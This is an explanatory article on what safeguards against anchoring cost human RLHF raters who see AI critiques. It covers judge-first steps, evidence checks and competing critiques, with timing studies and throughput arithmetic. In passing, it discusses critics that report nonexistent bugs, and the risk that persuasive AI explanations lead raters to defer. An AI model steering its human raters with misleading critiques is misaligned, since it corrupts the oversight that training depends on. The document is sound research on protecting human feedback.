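# What safeguards against anchoring cost human raters in time, fatigue and output

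## What are these safeguards, and what kinds of cost do they impose?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its answers. Developers pay raters ("annotators" or "labelers" in the technical literature) to make these judgments. In the usual task, called a comparison, the rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one.

Some raters also see comments from a critic, an AI model that points out what is right or wrong with an answer. Critics find faults that people miss, but they also make mistakes, which raters tend to adopt. A safeguard is a step added to the rating task to keep raters from following the critic when it is wrong. Every such step takes time, tires raters or reduces their output.

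### How ratings train a model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in four steps. First, raters rank possible answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters judged the same item, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then uses the rankings to build a reward model, a program that scores any answer by how much people would probably like it. Finally, the developer adjusts the AI to produce answers with higher scores.

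Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give in a form equivalent to this:

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The reward model has no other information about quality, so a mistaken choice counts as much as a sound one. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the AI directly on the comparisons, so the AI depends on them just as much.

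### Why raters get critics, and how a critic misleads them

Developers added critics because the answers were becoming too hard to judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI contractors with a median of five years' Python experience took around fifty minutes to review one piece of code, and they still caught fewer deliberately inserted bugs than the team's critic, CriticGPT. The team also ran a critic over ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had scored as flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, second raters who saw the critique gave a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Second raters who had no critique marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap is large, but the raters with critiques saw only answers the critic had flagged, and some of them may simply have believed it.

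Critics also report nonexistent bugs far more often than human reviewers do. The following example slightly extends one from the same paper. A user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it lies inside the folder "/safedir". Answer A checks whether the file's path begins with the characters "/safedir". This is a real security hole, because "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" would also pass. Suppose answer B correctly works out the file's true location and compares it folder by folder, but the critic attaches this comment to B: "Insecure: a similarly named folder would pass this check."

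The comment describes a real type of bug, but this code doesn't have it. A rater working alone might have traced through B and chosen it, but one who reads the comment first starts out believing that B is broken, and has to run a test or know the library well to correct that belief. If the rater picks A, the training data will contain a vote for the insecure function.

Psychologists call this anchoring, which *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) defines as relying too heavily on an initial suggestion. Here the suggestion is the critic's. The measurable result is overreliance, or how often a person follows the AI when it is wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) measured it with photographs of meals. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that misidentified that ingredient a quarter of the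 time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation from the start chose the wrong ingredient it suggested in 64% of cases and the right one in 8%. People without AI help chose the right one in 49% of cases on the same meals.

That unaided group matters because a person can agree with a wrong AI without being influenced by it, since hard items can mislead both. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts overreliance only when raters with AI assistance are less accurate on the items the AI gets wrong than raters working alone.

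Preferences raise a further difficulty because many comparisons have no agreed right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowd workers to tag conversation excerpts by theme, a task that allows several reasonable answers. The workers took up the AI's suggestions so readily that the overall distribution of labels changed, and the AI's measured performance rose when the researchers graded it against those labels. In such a task, anchoring shifts labels towards the AI's suggestions without producing identifiable errors.

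If raters of the same item all read the same bad critique, extra ratings will not average out the mistake. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may introduce consistent new biases into the labels. Because of the expense, they did not train a final model with and without critics to test this.

### The three families of safeguard

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept the AI's view. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty conclusions. Buçinca and colleagues built three versions: a button people had to press to see the AI's suggestion, a 30-second wait before it appeared, and a screen that asked for a decision first and allowed a change afterwards. The last is a judge-first step. In the file-opening example, the rater would see the two functions and two buttons, "A is better" and "B is better". The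 critique would appear only after the rater clicked one, and the rater could then keep or change the choice. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) applies the same order to a different job. Experts highlight passages and write notes on what matters, and the AI may only tidy the wording afterwards.

An evidence check requires raters to look at a source, a test result or a quoted passage before their rating counts. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had raters decide whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. In one version of the screen, a box above the sentence showed search results and a numbered list of word-for-word quotations, each linked to its web page. The box gave no verdict, reasoning or confidence score. Raters were free to ignore it, whereas a strict evidence check would keep the rating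 buttons locked until they had opened some of the evidence. For the file function, the box could show just the result of running B on "/safedir_old/passwords.txt", which is "access refused" and refutes the critic's objection without any argument.

Competing critiques keep the AI's arguments but pair them with opposing ones. Another screen in the same study showed two complete AI reports on one sentence, one with the verdict "Accurate" and the other "Inaccurate". For the code, one column would contain the case that B is insecure, and the other the case that B is safe and A is not. Since the columns contradict each other, a rater cannot follow both and can instead ignore both. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters did ignore them, because the paired reports contained twice as much text as the next longest display and accuracy stayed about where it was without help.

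Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. The company would then be paying for human ratings that only repeat the critic's opinion. Leaving out the critic's verdict, or contradicting it, addresses this danger.

### Four costs, and the arithmetic of two of them

Time is the most visible cost. Each safeguard adds seconds to each item, which the rater spends waiting, judging, opening a source or reading a second critique.

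How tiring or unpleasant a safeguard is doesn't depend only on how long it takes. Waiting 30 seconds requires little effort, while giving written reasons may be quick and still feel like a chore. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, the steps that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A safeguard can also backfire if it makes disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI-suggested figures against tables from company reports, and required some of them to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those people let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

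Some raters quit, and the developer has to pay their replacements to learn the guidelines before they produce usable labels. Others stay but hurry through the work. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the causes of flawed preference data, since hurried raters may rely on superficial features of an answer.

What remains is the labels that nobody produces because the raters were busy with the safeguard. This cost follows directly from the added seconds. Throughput is the number of finished labels per rater-hour:

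throughput = 3,600 / seconds per label

cost per label = hourly pay × seconds per label / 3,600

If a comparison takes 60 seconds and a safeguard adds 20, output falls from 60 labels an hour to 45, a loss of 25%. At a wage of $15 an hour, the cost of each label rises from 25 cents to about 33, an increase of 33%. The percentages differ because the loss of output is the added time divided by the new total (20/80), while the increase in cost is the added time divided by the original time (20/60).

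This assumes hourly pay. If the developer pays a fixed 25 cents a label, the safeguard appears to cost the developer nothing, but the rater's earnings drop from $15 an hour to $11.25. This gives the rater a good reason to rush the safeguard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends considering pay that does not penalise careful deliberation.

An extra 20 seconds matters more in a short task than in a long one. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labeling, human labels cost $0.083 each at £9 (about $12) an hour, which implies roughly 25 seconds a label if wages were the whole cost. At the slow end, raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) took 419 seconds to make a plain choice between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions. The table adds the same 20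 seconds to these tasks and to others already described.

| Task | Seconds per label | Labels per hour, before and after | Rise in cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech label (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*) | about 25 | 144 → 80 | 80% |
| Theme tags, no AI help (Schroeder and colleagues) | 54 | 66 → 48 | 37% |
| The worked example | 60 | 60 → 45 | 33% |
| Fact-check of one sentence, no AI help (Jain and colleagues) | about 143 | 25 → 22 | 14% |
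| Comparison of two long answers (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 419 | 8.6 → 8.2 | 5% |

A fixed delay would behave like this, but reading time would not, since long answers tend to come with long critiques and long sources. However, a step that only records thinking the rater already does can add little time. CH-Wang and colleagues also had raters highlight the passages they liked or disliked and give reasons, with about ten highlights per pair. The whole procedure took 455 seconds, 9% more than the plain choice. Ten highlights in 36 extra seconds suggests that raters marked the text during a careful reading they had to do anyway.

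The cost of raters' time also varies. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a collection of expert comparisons and rubric scores, values the time of its partner firms' staff at $1,000 an hour and that of its other annotators at $125. At those rates, twenty seconds costs $5.56 and 69 cents respectively, compared with about 7 cents at the hate-speech study's rate.

Every figure of this kind also depends on what the safeguard is compared with. The cost of a safeguard is the time it adds for a rater who already has the critic. A comparison with a rater who has no AI would also include the time spent reading the critique. A critic does not necessarily save time. Schroeder and colleagues' workers averaged 54 seconds an item without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them on the same excerpts, although an extra question about the suggestions' quality accounts for some of the difference.

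### Where the measurements come from

Few researchers have measured any of these costs on real preference labeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the available RLHF datasets often include timestamps but usually lack time on task, breaks and workload, and that little direct public evidence exists on strain in preference ranking. CH-Wang and colleagues timed real comparisons, with four raters and no critic. *JudgmentBench* records expert hours, but in its preference task experts also chose between outputs without seeing a critic's opinion.

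Most of the evidence therefore comes from substitute tasks: swapping ingredients in photographed meals, checking emissions figures, tagging conversations, and vetting AI answers against documents, as in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026). Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task comes closest to the real job because its raters judged actual chatbot output. Even there, the raw throughput figures don't show how AI help affected raters' speed. Unassisted raters completed 25.2 ratings an hour in the first round, and the second round averaged 14.2. But the second round contained only sentences on which the AI had lower confidence, and its average combines raters with and without AI help.

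The substitute studies probably overstate some costs and understate others. Many of their items take about a minute, so a given delay adds a larger percentage to the task than it would to a seven-minute comparison. Their sessions are also short, lasting about 15 minutes for Buçinca and colleagues' participants and about 35 for Schroeder and colleagues'. Participants can find a screen irritating in that time, but the sessions are much too short to show how it affects someone who rates answers all day.

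## How much time does it add to make raters judge before they see the AI's view?

In the experiments that timed it, judging first added between no measurable time and more than half the original time per item. Much of that variation seems to depend on how carefully people would have worked if they had seen the AI's answer from the start.

### The order of events

In a judge-first step, the rater makes a first judgment, receives the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes this as the classic "judge-advisor" design. In the file-opening comparison, the rater's choice after reading the critique becomes the label. In the ordinary AI-first layout, the comment is beside the code from the start and the rater clicks once.

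The cost of the step is the difference between the two routes:

time added = (judging alone + reading the critique + reconsidering) − (judging with the critique in view)

Unlike the fixed 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tried, making raters judge first adds an amount of time that depends on how they would have worked otherwise. It adds a click and a moment of reconsidering if the rater would have traced through both functions anyway, but nearly the full time of an unaided judgment if the rater would have skimmed the AI's critique and agreed with it.

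The developer also gets two choices per item instead of one, and comparing them shows how often the critic changed a rater's mind. Raters make the first choice before seeing the critique, so a bad critique cannot have led them to the same error in that choice.

### The same puzzles with and without a clock

The most direct measurements come from Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Crowd workers chose medicines for a series of imaginary aliens, using a list of each alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored one point and an acceptable one scored half a point. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of acceptable or wrong recommendations that a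 participant followed.

In the second of two experiments, 316 people each worked on puzzles for one 20-minute block. Half saw no clock. The other half saw a countdown for the block and a timer suggesting 60 seconds per puzzle. The timer turned orange and then red as it ran out, but they could keep working on the puzzle after that.

Without the clock, people who judged first took 79 seconds a puzzle, compared with 76 for people who saw the AI's recommendation at once. Their overreliance was 36%, compared with 41%. Neither difference was statistically significant. With the clock, people who judged first took 55 seconds, compared with 41, and their overreliance was 44%, compared with 59%. Both differences were significant. At these speeds, people who judged first would produce about 46 labels an hour without the clock and 65 with it, while people who saw the recommendation at once would produce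 about 47 and 88.

Time pressure changed the AI-first group more. That group spent 35 fewer seconds on each puzzle, and its overreliance rose from 41% to 59%. The judge-first group spent 24 fewer seconds, and its overreliance rose from 36% to 44%. People who could see a recommendation seem to have saved time by checking it less, which people who had to answer first couldn't do. Consistent with this, Rastogi and colleagues reported that people with more time to decide anchored less. If so, a developer who adds the step to a hurried team loses a quarter of its output but gets real protection, while adding it to an unhurried team takes very little time and gives very little protection.

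That reading is plausible but uncertain. Based on the standard errors, the true untimed difference could be anywhere from about 12 seconds saved to 18 seconds added, and the timed difference from 7 to 21 seconds added. These ranges overlap, so judging first may add just as much time when people aren't hurried. The judge-first group's timer also reset to 20 seconds for the revision after a first answer, giving them a suggested total of up to 80 seconds, compared with 60 for the AI-first group. Some of the 14-second gap may reflect that extra time.

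Judging first barely changed average scores. Under time pressure, people scored 76% when they judged first and 74% when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Without time pressure, they scored 79% and 77%. The scores had little room to change. The AI's recommendation fell short on 40% of puzzles, and under time pressure judging first reduced copying on those by 15 percentage points, or about 6 of every 100 puzzles overall. If people had found the best medicine on all six, the average score would have risen by about 4.5 points, roughly the smallest difference that could be distinguished from chance with groups of this size.

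### People who had once worked against a clock

The team's first experiment, with 159 people, seems to contradict the second. Everyone worked through four five-minute blocks, with the clock alternately on and off. Judging first added 17 seconds in both conditions, raising the time from 48 to 65 seconds with the clock off and from 39 to 56 with it on.

The two experiments probably differ because most of the "untimed" work in this one came from people who had already learned to hurry. Participants who began without a clock did one of their two untimed blocks after working against it, and those who began with the clock did both afterwards. Only about a quarter of the untimed blocks therefore came from people who had never been under time pressure. The team noticed that people who had worked against the clock largely kept up their pace once it was gone. AI-first participants took 48 seconds a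 puzzle in these untimed blocks, compared with 76 seconds in the second experiment's untimed group. On this reading, both experiments show that the step adds a lot of time for people who are in the habit of rushing, whether or not a timer is visible. Chance could also explain the mismatch, because 17 seconds falls just inside the range that the second experiment could not rule out.

If the habit explanation is right, raters on labeling teams who have worked to a quota may keep hurrying after a manager relaxes it. Judging before seeing the AI's view would then still add about as much time as it did under timed conditions.

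### Habitual followers and everyone else

The second experiment had another group, whose members got a random mixture of puzzles with no AI, with the AI's recommendation shown first, and with the recommendation shown after their own answer. Judging first added much more time in this group. In the timed condition, a puzzle took 66 seconds when people answered first and 43 when they saw the recommendation first. In the untimed condition, it took 95 and 60 seconds. One reason is that people rely more on advice they see only occasionally, an effect that Swaroop and colleagues found in the untimed condition, so they rushed through the puzzles that came with a recommendation. A developer who plans to apply the step to only some items should probably use these figures to estimate the added time, since the smaller ones come from people who always worked the same way.

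The team also used the mixed group to see who benefits from judging first. They split people into the half who copied weak recommendations more often and the half who did so less, and separated easy puzzles from hard ones, in which confirming the best medicine meant checking many alternatives. Under time pressure, judging first raised the accuracy of those who copied more from 55% to 70% on hard puzzles. On easy puzzles, it slowed them without improving their accuracy. Those who copied less did about equally well either way on hard puzzles, but were faster when they saw the AI's recommendation first. On easy puzzles, the order made little difference to them.

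A 15-point gain is large, but it comes from an exploratory analysis with only about 23 followers. The followers were also identified from answers given in the same session. Someone who happened to copy several bad recommendations on AI-first puzzles would be counted as a follower and would also lower that group's AI-first accuracy, which makes judging first look more helpful than it is.

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (2025), a follow-up on the same timed puzzles, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues used planted errors to identify the followers. Two planted errors on easy puzzles identified them with 92% accuracy, and participants had usually answered both puzzles about six minutes into the session. The team then used data from the earlier experiment to choose the best kind of help for each type of person and puzzle. They never chose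 the judge-first step for followers, who instead saw the AI's recommendation immediately when it was likely to be right and got no AI help when it was likely to be wrong.

Followers under this policy took 27 seconds a puzzle, against 26 for followers who always saw the AI first, and scored somewhat better relative to the AI, though the difference fell just short of significance. Withholding bad advice seems to take less time than showing it late. However, the experimenters knew which recommendations were wrong and labeled exactly those as "uncertain", whereas a real critic's confidence is a much less reliable guide to whether it is right.

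### Professionals on longer tasks

Swaroop and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), as finding no time difference. In that study, 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings each one contained. Eleven saw the AI's assessments along with the image. The other eight completed all 33 entries, pressed a button to see the AI's, and could then revise their own. The first group averaged 191 seconds per image, with a median of 139, and the second averaged 189, with a median of 152.

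The conflict with the timed puzzles is weaker than it looks. The fastest radiologist averaged little more than a minute per image and the slowest more than six, so with 19 people the comparison was very imprecise. Going by the standard errors, an increase of over a minute per image from judging first could have gone undetected. The radiologists were also more like the unhurried puzzle-solvers than the hurried ones, because they were specialists doing a version of their daily work with no clock on the screen, and they had to fill in the same long form in either order.

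Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the AI-first radiologists weighed the AI's assessments more seriously. When they reported a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 11% of cases, compared with 6% in the judge-first group. The judge-first radiologists' second stage was short partly because they made so little use of it. They often looked only briefly at the revealed assessments, and they changed 70 of 10,560 entries, or 5% of those where they and the AI had disagreed.

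Judging first gave the radiologists modest protection against the AI's errors. On findings where experts usually agree, the judge-first group was right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, against 62% for the AI-first group, but it was slightly less accurate when the AI was right (94% against 96%). Anchoring nearly vanished for findings that called for urgent care. Radiologists reported 67% of the urgent findings the AI flagged when they saw the flag first and 65% when they saw it afterwards. For other findings, the shares were 76% and 65%. Perhaps they looked closely at urgent findings in either order, and judging first adds little where people already do that. Judging first did feel slower. Asked on a seven-point scale whether the AI had sped them up, the judge-first group averaged 2.5 and the AI-first group 4.2.

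A larger and more recent trial did find some delay. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with an assistant built on GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final one and proposed next steps. Cases took 631 seconds on average when the AI went first and 688 when the doctor did, a 9% increase that was not statistically significant. Six doctors in the judge-first group did not follow the procedure, for instance because they pasted in the case without their own answers. Excluding them raised the judge-first average to 723 seconds, which was significantly longer than the AI-first average, by 15%.

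The 9% figure includes doctors who skipped part of the step, and the 15% figure excludes doctors from one group only, which undoes the random assignment. The trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), describes the time comparison as a t-test on cases. Each doctor contributed about four cases, and if the test treated them as independent, it would overstate the certainty of the result. Judging first did not visibly improve quality. Overall scores were 82%, against 85% with the AI first, and the AI-first doctors did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

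The table converts these times into output.

| Task and setting | AI first (seconds) | Judge first (seconds) | Change in time | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, no clock (Swaroop and colleagues, experiment 2) | 76 | 79 | +4% | 47 → 46 |
| Puzzles, clock (experiment 2) | 41 | 55 | +34% | 88 → 65 |
| Puzzles, clock off (experiment 1) | 48 | 65 | +35% | 75 → 55 |
| Puzzles, clock on (experiment 1) | 39 | 56 | +44% | 92 → 64 |
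| Puzzles, mixed group, no clock (experiment 2) | 60 | 95 | +58% | 60 → 38 |
| Puzzles, mixed group, clock (experiment 2) | 43 | 66 | +53% | 84 → 55 |
| Dog X-rays, averages (Fogliato and colleagues) | 191 | 189 | −1% | 19 → 19 |
| Medical cases, all doctors (Everett and colleagues) | 631 | 688 | +9% | 5.7 → 5.2 |
| Medical cases, procedure followed | 631 | 723 | +15% | 5.7 → 5.0 |

None of these people were rating AI answers for training. The medical cases are probably the closest match to a careful comparison of two long answers, since they also involve several minutes of reading before any decision. If the doctors' 9% to 15% carried over to a seven-minute comparison, judging first would add roughly 40 to 60 seconds. For short items under a quota, the timed puzzles are the better guide, and it is reasonable to plan for losing a quarter to a third of output.

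The doctors' trial also exposed a design fault that a labeling team could easily repeat. The AI assistant was told to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but in the judge-first group its input already contained those answers, so the anchoring shifted from the doctor to the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had gone first. A developer can avoid this without adding rater time by generating the AI's critique before the rater answers, or by never showing the AI the rater's choice.

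### What raters do after the reveal

The first judgment protects people only to the extent that they are confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 206 cases in which someone's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer in 82% of cases when they had given their own the lowest confidence rating, and in 36% when they had given it the highest. A hurried rater who clicks either button just to bring up the critique would lose only a second or two, but would presumably be about as easy to mislead as if they had seen the critique first.

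The opposite problem appears with experts. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) turned the two stages into two complete rounds. In the first, twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 educational videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In the second, they saw an AI judge's score and reasons for every item, rated how much they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had planted errors among the AI's scores. They counted 26 of these as valid, each at least two points away from the AI's real score. The experts knew the AI could be wrong but didn't know anyone had tampered with its scores.

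The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the AI's correct ones. They changed their own score in 21% of the ratings where they faced a planted score, but only about a sixth of those changes, under 4% of all such ratings, went towards it. When the AI was right, they changed their scores only 17% of the time. Some of this resistance is reluctance to reopen a finished judgment, and it does harm when the AI has found a real problem. In one video, the narrator put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and the AI caught the mistake after all 12 experts had missed it.

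On the items without planted errors, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points in the second round. No control group re-rated the videos without the AI, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Dong and colleagues give no rating times, but each expert made 120 blind scores and then 120 agreement ratings, with the AI's reasons to read for each.

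### Stating what matters first

In a related approach, which Dietz calls nugget annotation, people give their criteria before the AI suggests any. A nugget is one piece of information that a good answer must have, should have or should avoid. For a question about worldwide demand for avocados, an expert might highlight a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico and add a short note on why it matters. The AI rewrites the note as a question it can check, then looks for the same information in every other answer. The expert can preview which passages the question would match and broaden or narrow it before settling on the wording.

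The experts take notes while reading AI-written answers in random order, without the systems' names. They don't see an AI's opinion of those answers, so they have no verdict to anchor on.

An ordinary judge-first step takes time on every item, whereas an expert writes a list of nuggets once per question and can reuse it for any number of answers. Dietz describes a prototype and reports no user study or timings, but suppose the list takes 20 minutes to write. That is 30 seconds per answer if the question has 40 answers, but ten minutes per answer if it has only two, as in a dataset with a fresh question for every comparison. The method therefore suits repeated testing of many systems on a fixed set of questions better than collecting training comparisons. It also leaves the AI to match nuggets to answers, and a bad match would distort the score of every answer where it occurs, so the expert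 still has to spend some time inspecting the matches.

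## What does it cost to make raters check the evidence?

Judging first makes raters think, but it gives them no new facts. A rater who can't tell whether answer B handles folders safely still can't tell after entering a judgment, and then has only the critic's comment to go on. An evidence check supplies the missing fact. Most of the work is finding and reading the evidence, so a check can take more than two minutes or only about half a minute, depending on how much of that work a program has already done.

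### Where the time goes

In a full check, the rater picks out the claim, finds a source, reads it, decides whether it supports the claim, and records the reason. In the file-opening comparison, the claim is the critic's objection to answer B, the source is a test run of B, and the record is the pasted test output.

Researchers usually time the check as a whole, but their totals give a rough idea of how long each part takes. Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters took about 143 seconds a sentence, including the web search. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked a data-heavy article with AI tools. Sessions averaged 24 minutes and six verdicts, or about four minutes a verdict, including time spent choosing what to check. The AI had detected 88 of the 161 claims that participants highlighted, and they added the other 73 themselves.

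Much of the reading is unnecessary. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) combined three fact-checking datasets. In the one built from naturally occurring Wikipedia claims, each claim had 42 candidate sentences on average, and two were enough to judge it.

An AI can therefore save most of the time by doing the first three steps. Jain and colleagues' system splits a sentence into claims, searches the web and picks out quotations, then reasons about them and gives a rating. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did not over-rely on the AI. The team gave raters this help on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, and kept the AI's own ratings for the rest. Accuracy across all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when raters worked on those 280 without help. If the whole gain came from the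 280, raters' accuracy on them rose from 71% to about 85%.

When the AI also suggests answers, raters may do worse on the questions it gets wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 raters judge safety-related questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. In one version, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale but no supporting search results. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, the most common answer among three raters was right 37% of the time without the candidate answers and 21% with them. The team cautions that this comparison doesn't establish cause, but the result fits the pattern in Jain and colleagues' experiments.

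### Explanations are faster, until they are wrong

The best-known timings come from *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which gave 80 crowd workers 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool other people, and each took at least two Wikipedia sentences to verify. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, a ChatGPT explanation with a verdict, both, or ChatGPT arguments for and against the claim.

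*To Believe or Not To Believe* repeated part of the comparison with 162 people and a different task. An AI had filled in facts about three science articles, such as where a study took place, and the researchers made 30% of its answers wrong. Participants checked the answers against the full article, three passages from it, or an explanation by an AI told to justify the answer. The table shows how often people judged correctly with each. The percentages for this second study are calculated from the paper's overall accuracy and acceptance rates, so they are approximate.

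| Study | What people saw | Seconds per item | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | AI explanation | 61 | 87% | 35% |
| Si and colleagues | Ten paragraphs | 152 | 79% | 54% |
| Si and colleagues | Both | 162 | 87% | 43% |
| *To Believe or Not To Believe* | AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 40% |
| *To Believe or Not To Believe* | Three passages | 33 | 84% | 81% |
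| *To Believe or Not To Believe* | Full article | 46 | 91% | 74% |

In Si and colleagues' study, replacing ChatGPT's explanation with paragraphs cut output from 59 claims an hour to 24. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 74% with the explanation and 73% with the paragraphs. But on the 22% of claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people with the explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim, who were 49% accurate. The paragraphs removed this harm, but accuracy with them was still close to chance, at 54%. The arguments for and against did about as well as the paragraphs on these claims (56%). When ChatGPT was right, though, people who read the arguments were 73% accurate, which was worse than the explanation group.

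In the second study, the evidence check was both quicker and more effective. People took only eight seconds longer with the three passages than with the explanation, and they caught about twice as many errors. The task was easier, because all the evidence was in one short article and the wrong answers usually contradicted it. The passages were also much shorter than Si and colleagues' ten paragraphs, which totaled almost 1,900 words. People finished with those paragraphs in two and a half minutes, which is about three times normal reading speed, so they must have skimmed, probably with the help of the keywords highlighted on the screen.

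In the 2023 study, adding evidence to an explanation, as a labeling team might do with an existing critic, gave the least benefit for the time it added. People took 101 seconds longer than with the explanation alone, and the eight-point gain on ChatGPT's errors was not statistically significant. With only 16 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

These results are harder to apply when the AI is more accurate. At Si and colleagues' rates, people do better overall with the explanation than with the paragraphs when the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would score about 84% with the explanation and 78% with the paragraphs. But a team could score 95% without raters by accepting every verdict. The only reason to add a rater is to catch the remaining 5%, and raters catch fewer of those errors with the explanation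 than with the paragraphs.

### Asking for a supporting passage

Recording the reason for a rating takes little extra time. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to judge how relevant web pages were to a search. In one version of the task, workers only chose a rating, while in another they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took 27 seconds per judgment without copying a passage and 29 seconds with it, which lowers output from 133 judgments an hour to 124.

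The added time shrank with practice. All workers were slow at first and took longer to speed up when they had to supply a passage, but experienced workers eventually did both versions at nearly the same pace. The requirement also improved the ratings, even though nobody looked at the passages. A single judgment agreed with the official one 80% of the time when workers had to supply a passage, compared with 65% when they didn't.

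Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko had earlier found that collecting reasons roughly doubled labeling time. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, a fuller account of the web-page experiment, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) suggest that annotators in the earlier study had to mark more reasons per item or were more careful. To check whether average times in their own experiment had fallen only because slow workers quit, they followed the same experienced workers through their first 20 tasks and found that these workers still got faster.

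This doesn't entirely remove the selection problem. The experienced workers were 8% of the total, though they produced about half the judgments. As Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who found copying passages slow had a reason to leave or hurry, because both versions paid five cents. The two-second figure describes the people who chose to stay. Accuracy also improved among less experienced workers, from 62% to 75% in the part of the data still available for reanalysis.

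The result holds only partly for long AI answers. A rater judging a web page has to read it anyway, and the supporting passage is already on the page. Marking passages inside an AI answer is similar, and the raters in CH-Wang and colleagues' study did it in little extra time.

The evidence for a factual claim usually lies outside the answer, so a rater who is required to quote a passage must search for it and read it, once for every claim. If the critic has supplied quotations, the rater can easily get around the requirement by pasting one in unread. A program can verify that the pasted words occur in the source, but it can't detect whether the rater considered them.

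### When people bother to check

Whether raters check the evidence depends on how much effort it takes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, and check when doing so is easy compared with doing the task themselves.

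The team tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one, usually with 80% accuracy. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The highlighted route made no detectable difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid that was tedious to solve by hand. Replacing the highlighting with written directions ("left, up, right...") removed the benefit, because following them through the maze was hard work. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people tried that version. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned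 one cent.

The output of a test on answer B is like the highlighted route, and a paragraph arguing that B is unsafe is like the written directions. But few real checks are as conclusive as seeing a line go through a wall, and money may not have the same effect on raters either. Beck and colleagues found that performance bonuses had no consistent effect when people checked emissions figures.

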